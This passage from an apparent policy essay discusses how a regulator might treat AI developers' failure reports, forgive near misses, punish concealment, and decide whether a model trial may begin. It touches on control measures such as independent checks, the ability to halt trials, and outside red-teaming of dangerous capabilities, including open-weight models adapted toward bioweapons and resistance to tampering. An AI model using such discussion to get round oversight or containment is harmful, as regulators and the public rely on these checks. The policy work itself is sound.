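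For near misses, the regulator can usually waive the whole penalty. This should not weaken caution much, because the developer would still be penalized if a similar failure hurt someone. For incidents that cause harm, the regulator should set the penalty just low enough that the developer is better off reporting than staying silent (*f* a little below *pF − k*). If even a zero penalty would not achieve this, leniency cannot induce reporting, and the regulator needs more inspections, larger penalties for hiding failures, or better protection for whistleblowers.

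The regulator should never forgive false records, reckless conduct, a deliberate breach of a trial's limits, or a second failure from a cause the developer left uncorrected. It should leave victims free to claim compensation. It should also punish concealment, but a developer that comes forward late should face a lighter penalty than one that gets caught. Otherwise, a company that had hidden a failure for a week would have a strong reason to keep hiding it.

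None of this helps with a disaster too large to repair, because forgiveness comes only after the failure. The regulator therefore has to decide separately whether a trial may begin. It should refuse permission unless all of these conditions hold:

- Someone independent of the developer has checked that the trial's limits work.
- The regulator can discover serious failures without relying on the developer to report them.
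- People can stop the trial before its worst plausible failure becomes irreversible.
- The developer and its insurers could pay for the damage that might happen before then, and none of it would be beyond repair.
- The regulator has published the results that would expand, change or end the trial.

"Plausible" is the hardest word in this list to define. It has to cover disasters that haven't happened yet, or the rule would be useless for new technology, but if it covered every disaster anyone could imagine, no trial would start. A reasonable test is whether skilled outsiders, with full access to the model and a substantial budget, can get it to perform the dangerous steps. They will sometimes miss an ability, so the regulator should leave a wide margin, especially for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

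This rule would allow many trials of hosted models. It would forbid a developer from publishing the weights of a model that outsiders could adapt to help make a biological weapon. It would also forbid tests of a model's hacking skills on computers with an unchecked route to the internet. Some of the trials it blocked would have been harmless, and people would wait longer for the benefits of those trials.

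A developer that fails the test could change the trial and apply again. It could disconnect the test computers, run fewer copies at once, or build a model that never learned the most dangerous material. According to Tse and colleagues, models trained on data without hazardous content resist later tampering far better than models that developers try to make safe after training. Such a model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, so the outsiders would have to test for that too.
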